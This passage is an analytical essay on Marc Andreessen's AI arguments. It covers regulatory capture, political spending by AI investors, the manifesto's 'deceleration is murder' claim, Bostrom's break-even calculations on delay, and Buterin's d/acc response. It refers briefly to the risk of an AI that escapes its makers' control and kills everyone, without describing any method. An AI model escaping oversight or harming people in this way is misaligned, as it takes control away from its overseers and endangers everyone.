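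The fear that current AI will end the world looks disproportionate, but the fear that a later system might do so is not obviously a panic. The signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction were not warning of an imminent attack by GPT-4.

Andreessen's account of AI has changed somewhat since 2023. A podcast summary from a16z, *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (April 2026), describes him discussing breakthroughs in reasoning and self-improvement. He also argued that utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, because 8 billion people are messy and slow to adapt. This argument is more modest than the category error argument and easier to check. It depends on how quickly AI spreads, not on whether AI can have goals.

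He still talks about AI as something people use. In May, his firm's notes on his conversation with Rogan, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), reported his view that AI is less a replacement for people than "a universal layer of cognitive augmentation". The notes also mention the rise of AI agents, which fit that description less well because a person using an agent hands over the task and checks the result, whereas a person using a spreadsheet decides each step. Both conversations took place before the attack on Hugging Face, so neither includes his response to it.

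### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen says he would not normally question his opponents' motives, but will because their position is so extreme. He borrows a model that the American economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983. Yandle's example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the laws because they made money when their legal competitors had to close for the day.

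Andreessen moves the story of the Baptists and bootleggers to Prohibition in the 1920s and applies it to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI could end the world. His bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. He warns that the bootleggers usually win. For example, he writes, reformers wanted to break up the biggest banks after the 2008 financial crisis, but Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act and the same banks grew much larger.

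This is a useful warning about regulation. A licensing scheme for AI could protect OpenAI from startups even if everyone who voted for it was thinking about safety. But the argument is about who gains from a law, not whether the fear behind it is justified. Yandle's bootleggers would have profited whether or not the Baptists were right about drinking. Andreessen acknowledges this when he writes that reformers serve as cover "even when the Baptists are right".

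He then uses the model against safety researchers. He writes that anyone who earns a salary or receives grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. One of his links for this claim leads to a Stanford report on AI. Jacobs followed the link and found researchers who already worked at the university and had described many benefits of AI as well as some dangers. Jacobs called the accusation "a plain old lie".

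Andreessen also says that people who build AI and warn about it are boasting about how important their work is, and that those who sound most extreme belong to an apocalyptic cult. Together, his explanations cover nearly everyone who might disagree with him. A researcher paid to study the danger is, in his terms, a bootlegger, and one who gives up a salary to warn about it can be a cultist. It is hard to imagine a critic who would count against this theory, which is a problem by the standard he applies to the fear of AI.

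His own side has bootleggers by the same test. Andreessen Horowitz makes money when the AI companies it owns shares in become more valuable. Its investments have included Character.AI, and in 2026 it announced new stakes in others, such as TypeSafe AI and Cognition. Rules that slow these companies down or raise their costs could reduce the firm's earnings.

The firm has also gone into politics. In August 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It had $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI figures and other backers, and aimed to defeat candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation. Stan reported that Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and that the group wanted a single national set of AI rules that would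 override state laws.

Leading the Future's biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June 2026. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, though the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

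Public First also has donors with a stake in AI regulation, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave $1 million, according to Sledge. Anthropic has given millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. Andreessen could call this a clear case of bootlegging, since a rich AI company can afford rules that a startup can't. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. Andreessen expected in 2023 that the big AI companies would want regulation, but three years later people from two of the biggest were funding opposite sides.

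None of this proves that anyone is insincere. Andreessen may invest in AI because he believes it will save the world, just as a researcher may work in AI safety because she believes it won't. Janz profits from AI startups and still replied that Andreessen is wrong about the risk, which is a small piece of evidence that financial interest doesn't determine people's opinions.

Someone's motives matter when we have to take their word for something, but much less once their evidence is available. It is sensible to trust Anthropic's rating of its own models less than a review by outsiders, and to want the transcripts from OpenAI as well as its assurances.

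For decades, the leading scientific defender of leaded petrol was Robert Kehoe, a doctor whose research the lead and petrol companies paid for. He argued that the lead in people's bodies was mostly natural and harmless. His funding was a good reason to check his work, but it didn't prove him wrong. The geochemist Clair Patterson eventually did so by measuring the lead in seawater and polar ice and finding that most of it had arrived recently.

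## The claim that slowing AI costs lives and is a form of murder

Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023, four months after his essay on AI. Most of its roughly 5,200 words are about technology, markets and energy in general. In the few lines about AI, he writes that it can save lives "if we let it", and he names car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death it could fix. He then writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths "that were preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" a "form of murder".

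The slogan "deceleration kills" fairly summarizes his claim about lives, but it doesn't appear in the manifesto. Deceleration includes both regulation and a company's decision to hold back its own model for another month of tests. 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*, might lead readers to think he singles out regulation.

In June Andreessen wrote that people have a moral obligation to develop AI. In October he blamed deaths on those who delay it. The second claim is much stronger, because people can fail in an obligation without killing anyone, and he gives no argument for moving from the first to the second. Elsewhere in the manifesto he claims more mildly that advancing technology is "one of the most virtuous things that we can do".

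The language of deceleration was popular in effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose members want people to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. They call their opponents "decels". Andreessen ends the manifesto with a list of "patron saints" that begins with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, the accounts of two then-anonymous leaders of the movement. 404 Media noticed that he also had "e/acc" in his Twitter name.

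Andreessen says that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He lists "existential risk" first among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign" that he believes has lasted six decades. But anyone who calls a delay murder is accusing the people who caused it.

Near the end, Andreessen asks what world we are building "for our children and their children, and their children". He answers by quoting the British physicist David Deutsch, who says we have "a duty to be optimistic" because the future is open and we are all responsible for it. Deutsch adds that we have a duty to fight for a better world, which people who campaign for safer AI could say they are doing.

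### Does delay cost lives?

Delaying a technology that saves lives does lead to deaths. If a vaccine would save 1,000 children a week, about 4,000 would die because of a month's delay. But Andreessen claims that "any" deceleration of AI will cost lives, which is too strong. Postponing a chatbot that writes advertisements kills nobody, and delaying an AI weapon might save people.

In the Fortune article *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. At least Yudkowsky was, since he was willing to give up the exemption for biology in his proposed ban. Scientists also use general-purpose models, so limiting those could unintentionally slow medical research. Meyer also asked about the lives that AI could end, a question Andreessen doesn't answer in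 the manifesto.

A simple calculation can compare the two kinds of death. Let D be the number of people who die each year, f the share of those deaths that AI would prevent, and N the number of people alive. Let Δp be the amount by which a year's delay reduces the chance that AI kills everyone. The delay costs f × D lives and saves Δp × N on average, so it breaks even when

Δp × N = f × D.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), or about 62 million a year. If AI would prevent 10% of deaths, a year's delay would result in 6.2 million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives, in expectation, as it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points, or one chance in 1,300.

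Even if AI would prevent every death, a year's delay would break even if it cut the risk by only about 0.76 percentage points. A year's delay that cut the risk from 5% to 4% would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused. But if the whole risk were one in a million, a year's delay would cause far more deaths than it could prevent. Andreessen's charge of murder thus depends on the same estimate of the danger as his charge of moral panic.

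Δp is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it could be zero or negative. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Developers could move to less scrupulous countries, or governments could build a system of control to enforce the pause and keep it afterward. Chips could keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance more suddenly and dangerously once the pause ended. Andreessen's complaint is strongest in cases like these, where people would die waiting for cures and nobody would be any safer.

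Advanced AI might also protect people against other dangers, such as engineered viruses. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk of extinction only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others. Δp should therefore be the fall in total risk, not just in the risk from AI.

But f × D may overstate the harm from a pause. If people are as slow to adapt to AI as Andreessen said in April 2026, hospitals will need years to make full use of the AI they can already buy. A year's pause in building new models would then delay less than a year's worth of cures.

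The calculation also gives every death equal weight, although most people who die in an ordinary year are old and extinction would kill children too. If a cure gave the average patient 10 more years and extinction took 40 years from the average victim, the break-even point would fall from 0.08 to about 0.02 percentage points.

### Future people and people alive now

The calculation leaves out people who don't exist yet, and including them changes the answer. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that humanity loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives for every second it delays settling the nearby galaxies. Bostrom still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny part of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by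 one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion.

This is awkward for Andreessen, who seems to care about future people. In the manifesto he looks forward to 50 billion or more people on Earth and many more on other planets. If they count as much as we do, almost any delay that makes extinction less likely is worth the deaths it causes.

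Someone who cares only about people already alive has more reason to hurry, because those people are growing old, as Bostrom recognised in 2003. He developed this view in his 2026 paper on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He compares developing it to having a dangerous operation for a fatal heart condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and keeps their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, and x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

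When waiting can make AI safer, the best delay in his basic model is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before (1/40) and after (1/1,400) a successful launch. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. If the risk starts at 5%, the formula gives no delay. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months, and if it starts at 50%, more than nine years. In the last two cases, there is still a 19% chance at launch that everyone dies.

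That is a startling risk to accept, and it follows from how large the potential benefit is. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and these mostly lead to somewhat longer waits. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly, then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before putting it fully to use, when researchers can test the actual system. Even this pause would slow AI down, so by Andreessen's standard the deaths during it would be murder.

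Bostrom leaves future generations out of his analysis and says that it doesn't by itself support any policy. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still read Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerationism, a position he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Another objection is that Bostrom's test relies on average life expectancy, which doesn't show who dies so that others may live. A footnote in his paper says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. An AI that was certain to kill 97% of people at once and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would therefore also pass his test, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, yet almost everyone would consider it monstrous.

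Bostrom's paper also complicates Andreessen's claim of an obligation to children. Old and sick people have the most to gain from speed, because they may not survive a delay, whereas a healthy ten-year-old can wait 20 years for a safer launch. He adds that grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, and guesses that the two roughly cancel out. Some children are dying of diseases that AI might cure, but the argument that delay causes deaths is weaker for most children than for adults.

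### Killing, letting die and preventing a rescue

Even if a delay leads to more deaths than it prevents, it may not be murder. Philosophers distinguish between killing and letting die. Poisoning a man is killing him, while withholding the antidote from a man who has already been poisoned is letting him die. Most people think killing is worse when everything else is equal, which it often isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the examples of parents who let their children starve, which is appalling, and of killing in self-defence, which can be acceptable.

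Stopping somebody else from saving a life doesn't fit easily into the category of killing or of letting die. Hanser (1999), in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, treats it as a category of its own. He thinks it is a way of doing harm, because it violates the victim's right not to suffer interference, but morally equivalent to letting die. If he is right, people who stop AI from saving lives do harm, but what they do isn't as bad as killing.

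McMahan (1993) argues in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* that withdrawing aid that is complete and already working counts as killing, while abandoning aid that still needs the helper's effort counts as letting die. Someone who cuts a rope that is holding a climber safely to a rock kills him, but a rescuer who gives up halfway through hauling a climber up lets him die.

Suppose a man blocks a road to stop an ambulance from reaching a woman who is having a heart attack. The crew has a treatment that would save her. If he does it because he wants her dead, most people would call it murder, whatever they think of Hanser's category. Now suppose a town has no ambulance because it spent the money on a school. Some patients may die as a result, and the town may have chosen badly, but it hasn't murdered them.

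A regulator that keeps a heart drug off the market until trials are complete is partly like the man in the car, because it stops a company from treating patients who want the drug. The difference is that nobody knows yet whether the drug will cure them or kill them. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. In other countries, where pregnant women could take it, the drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children.

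A law requiring safety tests before a company releases a powerful AI is most like the rule for drugs. A company that slows its own work is more like the town. A permanent worldwide ban is closer to blocking the road, except that no one has built the ambulance yet and the people blocking the road believe it would kill everyone in town. If a government ordered hospitals to switch off an AI that was already keeping patients alive, that might well be killing on McMahan's account. But Andreessen is talking about AI that never existed, so no one would be taking away help that was already working.

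Murder also usually requires an intention to kill or something close to it, such as extreme recklessness. People can let others die on purpose, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of someone who lets a child drown in order to inherit his fortune. A regulator who asks for safety tests has no such purpose, because the tests would work just as well if nobody died while waiting. Andreessen does describe deceleration, together with de-growth and depopulation, as a wish for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death". Such a wish would supply the intention, but he gives no evidence that supporters of AI regulation have it.

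Regulators can still foresee that some people will die during a delay, so they need a good reason for it and should end it when the reason no longer applies. Doctors may stop a trial early when a drug is clearly working, because it would be wrong to keep giving some patients a placebo. A regulator who kept blocking the drug after that would deserve serious blame.

If foreseeing deaths were enough for murder, the charge would apply to many people besides those who slow AI. Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals and terrorists, so developers who release it can foresee deaths too. An investor who turns down a startup building an AI to detect cancer may also keep that AI from existing.

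Perhaps Andreessen only means that deaths from delay matter as much as any others. McMahan has some sympathy with this view, since he finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than the loss of a whole life. On this reading Andreessen has a good point, because people who die for lack of a cure are easy to overlook. But deaths caused by AI must then count just as much, so the dispute is about whether slowing AI would cause more deaths than it prevents, and this reading gives no grounds for calling anyone a murderer.

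### How people responded

When the manifesto appeared, Andreessen had influence with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, according to Axios, and was due to attend Schumer's AI forum the following week. 404 Media accused him of attacking a straw man, saying that most people like technology and disagree only about how to use it. It objected that he wanted to leave that question to markets, which favour venture capitalists. Meyer also complained of straw men but thought there was "a grain of truth" in the manifesto, since a few critics, such as Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, saw no good use for generative AI.

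Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* quoted the passage on car crashes and pandemics, which ends just before the lines about murder. It said that if Andreessen had stopped there, he would have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself. But it objected to his list of enemies, which includes "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". Andreessen's own firm has a code of ethics, and Meta, on whose board he sits, employs many people to work on trust and safety.

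The economics blogger Noah Smith also endorsed the manifesto, with a few reservations, in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, as a cure for the gloom of the 2010s. James Pethokoukis, an American writer on economic policy, said in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that the manifesto showed his own new book, for which Andreessen had written a blurb, had "got the big things right". Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, an October 2023 conversation in which the two partners answer questions about the manifesto.

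The most useful reply is *My techno-optimism* by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum (Buterin, 2023). He agrees with Andreessen that delay is harmful and calls the cost of even a decade of it "incredibly high". He thinks American regulators are far too slow to approve drugs, and he suspects that people notice 20 deaths in a failed experiment but not 200,000 deaths from a late treatment.

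But Buterin makes an exception for AI because he sees it as a new kind of mind that could overtake ours and, in the worst case, kill everyone. He also doubts that progress is self-correcting, and points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it.

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, air filters that stop diseases from spreading, and more secure software. Andreessen had also asked governments and companies to use AI for defence. But he trusts markets to guide technology well, while Buterin thinks the pursuit of profit alone won't lead people to develop the right technologies. *Defensive Accelerationism*, from the Center for AI Safety, noted that Buterin doesn't want to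 hand control of AI to governments either.

His proposal partly avoids the choice between speed and safety, because a better vaccine saves lives now and makes an engineered virus less dangerous. It would help most against people who misuse AI. Air filters and vaccines would do much less to stop an AI that had escaped its makers' control. If its makers needed another year to prevent that, they would still have to decide whether to wait.
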